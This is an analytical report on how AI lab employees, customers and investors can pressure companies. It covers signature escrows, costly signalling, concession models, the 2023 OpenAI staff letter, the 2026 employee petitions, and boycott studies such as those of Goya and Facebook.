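In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested a version of the idea in the laboratory. Participants could contribute to projects that went ahead only if they raised enough money. Such campaigns often stall because people wait to see what others give, so the researchers offered refund bonuses, paid to contributors if a campaign failed. Bonuses raised the success rate by half or more in some comparisons. Limiting them to early contributors worked about as well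 as offering them to everyone and cost less. They also found that the scheme could pay for itself, even after the payouts on failed campaigns.

This is good evidence that rewarding early commitment can prevent a stall when only money is at stake. Cash bonuses would be harder to use for a letter. A campaign to change a safety policy produces no revenue to cover them, and employees who might lose their jobs would need far more than 5 dollars. A company could also dismiss a letter because its signatories had been offered cash. Organisers may do better with a reward that people would want anyway, such as free legal advice for everyone who commits in the first week. Nobody appears to have tested that on employees.

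### Keeping names in escrow

*Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) describes another arrangement, in which an intermediary, the escrow, holds a statement and releases it only when a condition is met. One of its main examples is sexual harassment. A victim may be unwilling to be the first to accuse a powerful person but willing to be the second. She lodges her complaint with the escrow, which forwards it only if others lodge complaints against the same person. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a matching system on this principle for survivors of sexual assault.

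An escrow for a letter combines the conditional pledge with secrecy. Take Granovetter's second crowd, where one person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and there is one person at every threshold from 3 to 99. Ask them to sign an ordinary public letter and only one signs. Now put the letter in an escrow that publishes at 40 names:

- Forty people have thresholds of 39 or below. Each can safely deposit a signature, because publication guarantees at least 39 others.
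- The escrow shows nobody the names while it waits. When the fortieth signature arrives, it publishes all 40 together.
- The person with a threshold of 40 now sees 40 names and signs. That makes 41, so the next person signs, and the list can grow to 100.

The gap that stopped the public letter no longer matters, because the escrow makes the signatures public only once their number is well past it. If only 31 people had deposited signatures by the deadline, the escrow would have deleted them, and management would not have learned who had signed or how many.

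A single minimum is difficult to choose. If it is 20, the escrow could publish before the list is long enough for the more cautious people, and if it is 90, the escrow might never publish. One solution is to let each person set a private minimum. The escrow then publishes the largest group whose size meets every member's minimum. For example, 20 people might be willing to appear on a list of at least 20 names, 15 more might want at least 35, and another ten might want at least 60. The escrow can then publish 35 names and keep the last ten private. With a single minimum of 40, it would have published none of them, because only 35 people were willing to appear on a list of that length.

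An escrow moves the risk from the early signatories to whoever runs it. A leak or a court order could reveal the deposits, so people need to trust the operator or its encryption. Fake names are another danger, because if ten of the 40 are fake, 30 real people are exposed on terms they did not accept. Checking identities carefully therefore protects the signatories as well as the letter's reputation.

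### How the 2026 letters handled names

The two large employee letters of 2026 dealt with these problems differently.

| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Request | Keep refusing two military uses of the companies' models | Support international work on tools to pace automated AI research |
| Early count | About 225 | 1,134 on the first day |
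| Later count | Nearly 900 by 10 March | 1,324 by 2 August |
| Anonymous signatories | About half, when the total was over 450 | 24 per cent on the first day |

Both letters verified signatories without requiring them to be named publicly. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that all the signatories of the military letter, including the anonymous ones, had been verified as current employees. The original organisers came from outside the two companies, so nervous employees did not have to give their names to a colleague. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Verification addresses the complaint that anonymous signatories might be invented, but readers still have to trust whoever checked them.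 Signatories can also put themselves at risk by using a work email account to prove their employment, because the message leaves a record on a system the employer controls.

The difference in anonymity may reflect what each letter asked. The February military letter pressed executives during a negotiation with a powerful customer, while several executives had themselves signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition. But the letters also drew on different workforces. Almost 400 of the first 450 names on the military letter came from Google, whereas Anthropic supplied nearly half of the names on *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the petition's public list, posted on GitHub on launch day, allows a rough comparison (akrolsmir, 2026). About a third of Google's signatories on that list withheld their names, compared with about a fifth of everyone else. Google's signatories were more cautious than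 others about the petition, but less cautious than the signatories of the military letter had been.

The list put senior people first. On 29 July, the site showed visitors 20 names unless they asked for more. The chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI came first, and Amodei was seventh. Almost all the anonymous entries, each listed with an employer, came at the very end. The organisers also considered how recognisable the names were. In a remark that Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred his pseudonym.

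Listing executives first reassures junior staff that signing is unlikely to anger the boss. Participation was highest at Anthropic, where that reassurance was strongest because the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz also reproduces, divided the number of signatories by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the count of signatories seems to include people from the rest of Google. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI risk, so its staff might have signed at a higher rate even if its leaders had not.

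Workers at Amazon went further in concealing their names. In 2025, more than 1,000 of them signed a letter to their chief executive about the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*). Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published the letter and listed the signatories by job title, such as "Principal Engineer, AWS". Job titles show colleagues which parts of the company object and how senior the objectors are. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to sign, who may want to know whether a respected colleague has done so.

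### Many names or a specific demand

A broad statement attracts more signatures but reveals less about what each signatory believes, as with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Suppose 80 employees think AI poses serious risks, 50 of them also want the government to prepare tools for a slowdown, and 20 of those 50 want their employer to pause now. A letter that mentions only the risks can get 80 signatures, while one that includes all three positions can get 20. However, management cannot tell from the 80 signatures whether 20 of the signatories want a pause or 70 do.

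*Pacing the Frontier* took the middle course by asking for the ability to slow down without asking for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. He credits it with separating preparation from action, using "pacing" instead of "pause", and leaving the worst risks partly unstated. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping AI development and called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. viemccoy would presumably not have signed a demand for a pause.

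Nate Soares of MIRI objected, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the letter's vague phrase "address emerging risks" let readers think of recent hacking incidents when some signatories meant the end of human control. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary for broad support. Soares is right that it weakened the letter, because a government could fund some research on verification, describe the request as granted, and leave the signatories who feared extinction with very little.

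Some of the lost detail appears in signatories' personal comments on the site. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that careless attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would be well prepared. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". All four signed the same sentence, but they would probably disagree over the first serious proposal for carrying it out. Only 70 of the 1,134 original signatories left a comment, however, so the comments are weak evidence of how the other 94 per cent would divide.

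The military letter made a narrower demand. Staff could later check a signed contract against the two uses the letter opposed, which is much easier than deciding whether a government has supported an international effort. The narrower demand may have put some people off, but the smaller number of signatures is not enough to establish this, because the letters also differed in timing, risk and the companies their signatories came from.

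Organisers could add optional statements below the broad text of a single letter. Signatories might tick one box to support mandatory outside testing and another to say that they would refuse certain work. The total number of signatures would remain large, and readers could see how many people chose each option. But a small number beside the strongest option might make it look fringe.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

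In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang report an experiment in Hong Kong which found that people were less willing to act when they expected more company, contrary to the assumption so far. Before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they thought would. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group the true share of surveyed students who planned to attend. After the march, they asked who had gone.

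Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of the turnout and became less likely to attend, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to attend. The researchers chose at random who received the information, so the difference is hard to attribute to keener students having different expectations.

Economists call participation a complement when each person becomes more willing to act as more people do, and a substitute when each person becomes less willing. Granovetter's model assumes that participation is a complement. The Hong Kong students treated joining the march as a substitute, and many seem to have reasoned that the march did not need their participation.

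Someone weighing up whether to join might ask whether

(added chance of success × value of success) + social reward > personal cost,

where the added chance is how much one more participant helps. A larger crowd usually lowers the personal cost. It may raise the social reward, since people like to take part with friends. Its effect on the added chance depends on how close the campaign is to its goal. If a walkout needs 40 people, an employee who expects ten others adds nothing, one who expects exactly 39 others makes the difference between failure and success, and one who expects 80 again adds nothing. Other people's participation therefore encourages her up to a point and afterwards gives her a reason to stay at her desk.

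The 2016 march was a legal annual event that had usually been peaceful, so a larger crowd probably did little to make anyone safer. That gave people more room to stay home and rely on others to march. An employee thinking about signing a letter that criticises her employer has more to fear from standing out, so the number of other signers should matter more to her. This comparison is a guess, because nobody has repeated the experiment inside a company.

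Friends' participation may influence people differently than a large anonymous total does. In a later experiment, the Hong Kong researchers and Leonardo Bursztyn gave randomly chosen students an incentive to attend one march. *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021) reports that this made students more likely to attend a later march, but only when enough people in their own circle had received the incentive too. Similarly, an employee may sign a letter because three people on her team did, even if hearing that 1,000 people had signed it didn't persuade her.

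The direction of the effect can also vary between movements. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel, Johannes Hermle and Christopher Roth ran experiments before two pairs of rival protests in Germany. They gave supporters high or low estimates of their own side's turnout. The high estimate made supporters of the left-leaning movement more willing to attend and supporters of the right-leaning one less willing. The researchers think stronger social motives on the left best explain the difference.

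An organiser should therefore be careful about announcing that a campaign is already a great success. When a public count shows 35 of 40 pledges, each person still waiting can see that one more name could matter. When 1,134 names are already published, the next signatory needs some other reason to sign, such as showing that a particular team or office objects. An escrow that hides its running total avoids part of the problem, because potential signatories can't tell whether theirs would be the fifth signature, the fortieth or one the letter doesn't need.

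## What makes a company take a signal seriously?

After an open letter is published, executives have to judge what its signatories would do if the company ignored them. A thousand people can sign a statement and then keep working as before, so their agreement is more convincing if they risk or give up something to express it.

### Why cost makes a claim believable

The standard account of this comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how an employer can identify more productive applicants when it cannot observe productivity before hiring. Spence showed that education can distinguish them from less productive applicants, even if it doesn't make anyone more productive, as long as less productive people find it harder to obtain.

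In his example, an applicant is worth either 1 or 2 to the employer. Education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants don't bother if

1 > 2 − *y\**,

and the more productive ones find it worthwhile if

2 − *y\**/2 > 1.

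Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. Everyone who reaches that level is then worth 2, as the employer assumed. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Spence counted psychic costs as well as time and money, so his argument also applies to protest. Suppose two engineers would each lose 500,000 dollars by resigning over a military contract. One would give up 800,000 dollars to avoid the work, while the other finds it mildly distasteful and would give up 50,000. Only the first resigns. Management can't see how either of them feels, but it can infer from the resignation that her objection was strong.

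A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a conviction because it requires a sacrifice that people without the conviction would not make. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender has no reason to mislead, so a manager normally believes an engineer who reports a bug. The manager has more reason to doubt an engineer who says she will quit unless the company drops a contract, because an engineer with no intention of quitting would also want the company to believe the threat.

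A campaign needs an act that half-hearted supporters would refuse. Resigning doesn't always meet this standard, because an engineer with a better offer from a rival gives up little by leaving. Her departure may have more to do with the job market than with the contract. Once an act does rule out half-hearted supporters, a larger sacrifice adds no information. In Spence's example, raising *y\** from 1.2 to 1.8 hurts the productive applicants and gives the employer no new information.

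A reputation for honesty can make a signal credible even when sending it takes little sacrifice. Spence points out that people who return to a market repeatedly have a reason to build such a reputation, unlike most job applicants. People signing their first open letter have no track record, but a lasting staff organisation that had carried out its past threats might be believed when it made another.

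### From an anonymous signature to a resignation

Employees can choose among acts with very different costs.

| Act | What the person gives up | What the company can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Signing anonymously | A few minutes, and some risk of exposure | The person agrees with the text |
| Signing by name | Perhaps a manager's goodwill or a promotion | The person will risk some harm to their career |
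| Striking | Pay, and possibly the job | The person will stop work, at least briefly |
| Forfeiting equity | Shares that may be worth millions | The objection matters more to the person than a large sum |
| Resigning | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside the company | The person will no longer do the work |

The order is approximate, because the same act is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. Even the last two rows can change places. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI let eligible current employees sell up to $10 million of stock each in a 2024 sale to SoftBank, but guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Someone who resigned before the sale with $10 million of vested stock would have kept the shares but might have been unable to sell most of them. Giving up the shares would have been a far larger sacrifice than leaving the job.

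Fewer employees take part in a protest when it requires more personal risk or sacrifice. Suppose 1,000 employees would sign a letter anonymously, 500 would sign by name, 60 would strike and five would resign. A manager could dismiss the objectors as a tiny minority after seeing only the resignations, or assume that nobody felt strongly after seeing only the anonymous letter. In 2026 the laboratories saw both kinds of evidence, as *Pacing the Frontier* drew more than 1,200 signatures and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

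### Why an unexpected signature counts for more

Executives may already know who usually objects. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who tries to judge from the size of a protest whether a policy is bad. Some protesters are "extremists", who want the policy changed so much that they would protest whatever they privately knew about it, so the leader learns nothing from their presence. Many moderates care too little to take part if doing so is a significant burden. Other moderates protest because of something they have learned about the policy. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if enough people remain.

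Suppose 40 employees at a laboratory usually sign safety letters, and management would reconsider a decision if at least 30 others objected. If a letter has 60 names, including all 40 regular signatories, only 20 others have signed, so management ignores it. If a letter has 45 names, including only ten of the regulars, 35 others have signed, so management reconsiders. Management may also learn something from the absence of the other 30 regulars, who perhaps thought the letter was too weak. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) presents a later version of the model that treats abstentions as another source of information.

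Managers may learn less from an act that requires a greater sacrifice, because moderates have less at stake than extremists and are the first to drop out as the sacrifice grows. An employee who has warned about every model for three years gives up a lot by resigning, but the resignation may surprise nobody. Managers could learn more from the signatures of 50 product engineers who had never signed anything before.

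The leader in Lohmann's model can also miss good information. An employee who objects to every release may have found a real danger in the latest one, but managers can't tell that from her objection alone, so she would need to show them the evidence.

The model may also fit a company poorly because Lohmann's leader wants to know whether a policy is wrong, while an executive may be more worried about who will leave. If 30 habitual objectors resign, the company loses 30 people even if it expected them to object.

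### What refusing costs and what conceding costs

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied the American civil rights movement from the side of the businesses and officials it targeted. In Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, he explains their responses by comparing two costs. The disruption cost is what the movement makes a target lose by refusing, and the concession cost is what the target loses by granting the demand. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, summarise his predictions:

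| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Follows local custom | Resists |
| High disruption cost | Concedes | Wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The bottom right cell is probably the most relevant to AI companies, because a serious demand for safety can threaten their main source of growth. If valuable staff make such a demand, Luders's scheme predicts that the company will offer small concessions, such as a sympathetic statement, long before it changes its conduct.

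*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2005), by the economists David Baron and Daniel Diermeier, models the choice more formally. A campaign consists of a demand, a reward for accepting it and a threatened harm for refusing. The target concedes if its profit after conceding, plus the reward, is at least its current profit minus the harm. In one variant, the campaigners may fail to raise the money they need to deliver either the reward or the harm, so the target multiplies both by the probability that they raise it.

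If we leave out the reward and add the cost of encouraging others to make demands, a company should concede when

*p* × *L* > *C* + *F*.

Here *p* is the probability that people carry out their threat, *L* is what the company loses if they do, *C* is what it loses by conceding, and *F* is what it loses by inviting further demands.

One reason to take *F* seriously is that, in the model, campaigners make larger demands of a target that seems more likely to give way, so a company that concedes once may attract bigger demands later. Baron and Diermeier also show that if campaigners can't commit to leaving a company alone after it improves, the company has no reason to improve in advance. Staff who want a concession therefore benefit from a reputation for stopping once they get what they asked for.

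Suppose that 30 researchers threaten to leave a laboratory unless it delays a new model by three months for outside testing. Losing each of them would cost the laboratory 20 million dollars in delayed work and recruitment, so *L*, the loss if they all leave, is 600 million. Management thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will go, which makes the expected loss from refusing 300 million. Conceding would cost 200 million, made up of 150 million in lost sales from the delay and the 50 million that management expects further demands to cost. The laboratory should therefore concede.

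The figures are invented, but they show how easily the decision can change:

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* + *F* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 150 + 50 = 200 | Concede |
| Replacements are easy to find, so each departure costs 5 million | 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 150 + 50 = 200 | Refuse |
| A rival releases its model on time and takes customers | 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 350 + 50 = 400 | Refuse |
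| The same rival also offers all 30 researchers jobs | 0.8 | 600 | 480 | 350 + 50 = 400 | Concede |
| The rival agrees to the same delay | 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 50 + 50 = 100 | Concede |

*Amounts are in millions of dollars.*

In the original case, the laboratory should concede if it thinks the researchers are more than one-third likely to leave. If they were easy to replace, losing them would cost only 150 million, less than the 200 million cost of conceding, so the laboratory should not concede even if it were certain they would leave. Automating AI research could therefore greatly weaken staff's leverage by making them easier to replace.

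A rival makes a delay more damaging to the company by racing ahead, but it also makes unhappy researchers' threat to leave more believable by recruiting them. The table may understate the second effect because it leaves out what the researchers could teach their new employer.

Staff may be able to change a rival company's behaviour themselves. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's managers order a switch to a type of model that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If Anthropic's staff said yes, refusing the order would do OpenAI less harm. The post acknowledges that other companies could still build the model.

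The calculation makes the company look more mechanical than it is. It could reject the delay and offer the researchers bonuses to stay, which would work on those who care less about the testing than they claimed. Managers may also consider more than money. Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme on Northern Ireland in 1968, where the minister of home affairs, William Craig, faced both rising civil rights protests and threats from loyalist groups. Under the scheme, he should have wavered, but he resisted consistently and went on opposing the movement for years after losing his cabinet post. They conclude that the scheme should also account for ideology and emotion. Similarly, a chief executive might refuse even a cheap delay out of a belief that a less careful rival would win the race, or grant an expensive one because they share the researchers' fears.

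### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The largest threat to leave an AI company so far was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not a particular safety policy. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed, according to The Information. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* reports that by Saturday night most employees, including Murati, had publicly supported Altman.

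On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said it would hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

In a letter released on Monday, staff demanded that the board resign, that Altman and Brockman return, and that Bret Taylor and Will Hurd become independent directors, according to Mobile World Live. Early reports gave about 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. The three other directors initially held out and were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Altman returned as chief executive late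 on Tuesday night.

The threat was hard to dismiss because the employees had somewhere to go. Their letter said Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as quoted in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with hardware, so the staff could expect to continue similar work there. Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

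Near-unanimity made leaving less risky for each employee. An engineer who resigns alone loses her colleagues and may set back her career, but one who leaves with 700 others keeps most of her team. Staying would also have become less attractive, since little would have been left to work on.

The board had little time. In the letter, staff threatened to leave "imminently", though they set no date. Some customers were approaching OpenAI's rivals in case the crisis continued, and investors were considering legal action that could begin the next day.

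It is less clear that most of the staff would have left. The letter said only that they "may choose to resign". A former employee later told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. These are anonymous recollections from a single report, so they are weak evidence of what 747 people intended. But even a partial bluff could work, because the potential loss was so large and, in the inequality above, a high *L* can make up for a low *p*.

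OpenAI's board also had unusual incentives. SemiAnalysis notes that it had no legal obligation to shareholders, so it did not have to respond to a fall in the company's value. Losing the staff might have mattered more, because they could have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, outside the board's control.

This episode doesn't show that AI staff can win safety commitments in the same way, because none of the letter's demands was a safety commitment. The board had not clearly explained why it dismissed Altman, so we also can't infer that the signatories had considered a safety concern and rejected it.

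Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without him. After he returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale, which could reach $1 billion or more, was back on track. Employees who admired Altman and employees who cared only about the money therefore both had reason to sign the letter, so signing did not meet Spence's condition for an informative signal, at least as a test of loyalty to Altman. By Monday night, declining to sign may also have been riskier than signing, because only 23 people had not signed and Altman might soon be back in charge.

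Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors also wanted Altman back, so we can't tell how much the signatories achieved by themselves. Many of the same investors would probably oppose employees who asked for a slower release. Those employees would also need another employer willing to hire many of them and respect their reasons for leaving.

The episode is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a board that was ready to resist gave way within days when nearly all of the company's staff had credible job offers elsewhere. Thirty researchers with similar offers could also have considerable influence if their work was hard to replace and their demand was easy enough to grant.

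### When the executives sign too

Sutskever and Murati's signatures in 2023 showed the remaining directors that they had lost an ally and could not count on the existing leadership to run the company without Altman. Sutskever sat on the board and had voted to dismiss Altman. By signing three days after the dismissal, he reversed that vote and asked for the board's removal, which was publicly embarrassing. Murati had been the board's first choice to replace Altman.

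Executives' signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are harder to interpret, because the petition's demand was directed at the government. The executives may have sincerely agreed with their staff. Axios observes that company co-founders and chief scientists were joining calls to slow AI that had previously come from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Lohmann's leader would pay attention to that change. The signatures of chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta were stronger evidence of such a change than Amodei's, because Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. Signing also gave journalists and employees something to quote if an executive later opposed the policy.

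The executives may instead have signed because they had little to lose by meeting the demand. *Pacing the Frontier* did not require any company to delay a model, so *C* was close to zero. It could even have been negative for a company that expected government limits to hold back its rivals. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) describes a similar problem with politicians' symbolic acts. Politicians want voters to think they share the voters' goals whether or not they do, so at first sight voters learn little from a politician's claim to agree.

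Executives may also welcome a mild request because it protects them from a harsher one. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* gives the example of Staples, an office-supply retailer that faced pressure from the Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group. That pressure made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for Staples and strengthened Greenpeace's position. Similarly, an AI company with some employees demanding an immediate pause might prefer to support those asking for government research.

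These explanations are compatible. An executive may sincerely want a slowdown and also want competitors to bear the same cost. Baron and Diermeier report that after Citigroup gave in to a Rainforest Action Network campaign, the bank's chief executive offered to call the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. He had a commercial reason to make the offer, but it could still help the campaign.

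When executives sign, their employees' signatures also become harder to interpret. Some employees may sign partly to please the chief executive, so management learns less about what they would do if they disagreed with management. Organisers could test this by asking the same signatories, including the executives, to support a second request that would require a sacrifice from their own company, such as delaying its next model until outside testers had finished their work.

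## When can customers, business buyers and investors move a company?

Customers and investors withhold money rather than labour, so a company can estimate the cost of their protest more easily than the cost of an employee protest. That cost is usually small. Boycotts still win concessions, but sales often barely change, or they recover within weeks, so the research suggests that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation.

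### Which boycotted companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) compared companies that gave in to a boycott with companies that held out. Brayden King, who studies management at Northwestern University, drew his sample from boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (about 37 per cent) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

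Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. Earlier sales declines made no statistically significant difference, although King had expected them to make a company more vulnerable. He concluded that executives probably see a boycott as a greater threat to their reputation than to their revenue.

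King developed the idea in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), which separates two kinds of harm. Market disruption makes it harder for a company to earn or use money, and he measured it by the fall in the share price. Mediated disruption works through press coverage that links the company to a problem, and he measured it by the amount of national coverage. The study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day that national coverage continued.

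The two studies seem to disagree about companies with good reputations. In the first, these companies were less inclined to concede. In the second, their share prices held up at first, but boycotts against them attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies with no reputation ranking, and King advised them to concede early. Both findings make sense if an admired company can ignore the first announcement but has more to lose as coverage continues. It may be most vulnerable once its reputation has started to decline. An AI company that recruits and sells on its reputation for safety could be in that position, though King's data end long before such companies existed.

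His success rates also include some demands that were easy to meet. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. Withdrawing one advertisement costs a carmaker very little, but delaying a model could lose an AI company a large part of a year's growth. We should expect demands that expensive to succeed less than a quarter of the time.

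### The boycotts nobody noticed

King could study only boycotts that reached a newspaper. According to a 2003 article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and data on every attempt, if anyone had it, would probably show that most failed.

The error could be large. Suppose activists launch 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 133 of them. Of the reported boycotts, 33 win something, as do five of the 867 unreported ones. A researcher working from newspapers would find a success rate of 25 per cent, but the true rate would be 3.8 per cent. An organiser who can't count on coverage should plan around the lower figure.

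Selection also makes it harder to measure the effect of coverage. Journalists may write more about a boycott that already seems to be working, so some of the coverage may be a result of its success rather than a cause.

A recent study avoids part of this problem by starting with news about companies instead of organised boycotts. Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee looked at what shoppers did after the press reported that a retailer had behaved badly on environmental, social or governance issues. Their data covered store visits and card payments for more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. According to University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026), store visits often fell by less than one a day and nearly always returned to normal within six weeks, even in the most socially conscious areas. In many places new shoppers replaced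 those who left.

This study still misses bad behaviour that never made the news, but coverage should have made a reaction more likely, which makes the small effect more striking. Target is one exception. The university's summary says its sales have not recovered from a drop that began when it scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups. The summary also suggests that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power than shoppers, but the results it describes concern only shoppers, so they don't show how much power the other groups have.

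### When a boycott brings in customers

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. Prominent Latino figures called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. Press coverage made serious harm to the company look likely, but only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott.

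Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) matched county election results to the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent in the two weeks after the remarks, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). In heavily Republican counties they rose by 56.4 per cent. Latino customers, the core of Goya's market, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The boycott had a small, temporary effect in heavily Democratic counties, according to INFORMS's *Political controversy triggered by Goya CEO's Political Statements in 2020 Sheds Light*. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect any increase in sales.

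Tuchman suggests that the buycott outweighed the boycott because only about 7 per cent of American households regularly bought Goya products, so many more people could start buying them than could stop. Some products, such as its adobo seasoning, also had no close substitute.

Evidence from one food brand doesn't show how chatbot users will behave, but parts of the explanation carry over. An AI company that takes a side in a political dispute may attract people who agree with it, and a monthly subscription is almost as cheap to try as a can of beans. Tuchman also thinks that boycotts and buycotts may last longer when other people can see which brand someone uses. Most people use chatbots in private, though a public post about cancelling a subscription makes the choice visible for a day or two.

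### The advertisers who left Facebook

Consumers are numerous and hard to organise. Civil rights groups instead tried to pressure Facebook through its business customers. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, asked companies to stop buying Facebook advertisements during July 2020 and made nine demands about hate speech and support for its victims. It came weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, when many companies felt pressure from their own staff to act on racism.

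More than 1,000 of Facebook's 9 million-plus advertisers publicly joined the 2020 boycott of the company (Hsu and Lutz, 2020, *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*). Nine of its 100 largest advertisers formally announced a pullback, and their spending fell from $26.2 million to about $500,000. The top 100 as a whole spent 12 per cent less in the first 29 days of July than the top 100 had a year earlier. The spending figures are estimates by Pathmatics, an analytics firm, not Facebook's own.

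The 2020 advertiser boycott over hate speech did little to slow Facebook's growth. Its advertising business grew at about the same rate in early July as a year before, and most of its income came from small businesses, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). Abril's *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* (2020) reported that revenue for the quarter that included the boycott rose by 22 per cent to $21.5 billion. The pandemic had pushed small shops to sell and advertise online, which probably hid some of the damage. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and most did return.

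Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were still boycotting Facebook in November. Microsoft, Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, spent $5.1 million a month before the boycott and almost nothing in the next quarter. Lego moved some of its advertising to Instagram, which Facebook also owned.

Facebook nevertheless made changes. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) studied the campaign using more than 100 documents and eight interviews. The campaign claimed credit for a new senior civil rights post at Facebook, a team to study bias in its algorithms, the removal of some extremist groups and the promise of an independent audit. Facebook also banned Holocaust denial that autumn. On this report's scale, these changes range from written commitments to changed conduct, and the audit would have reached the fourth step if outsiders could check the results.

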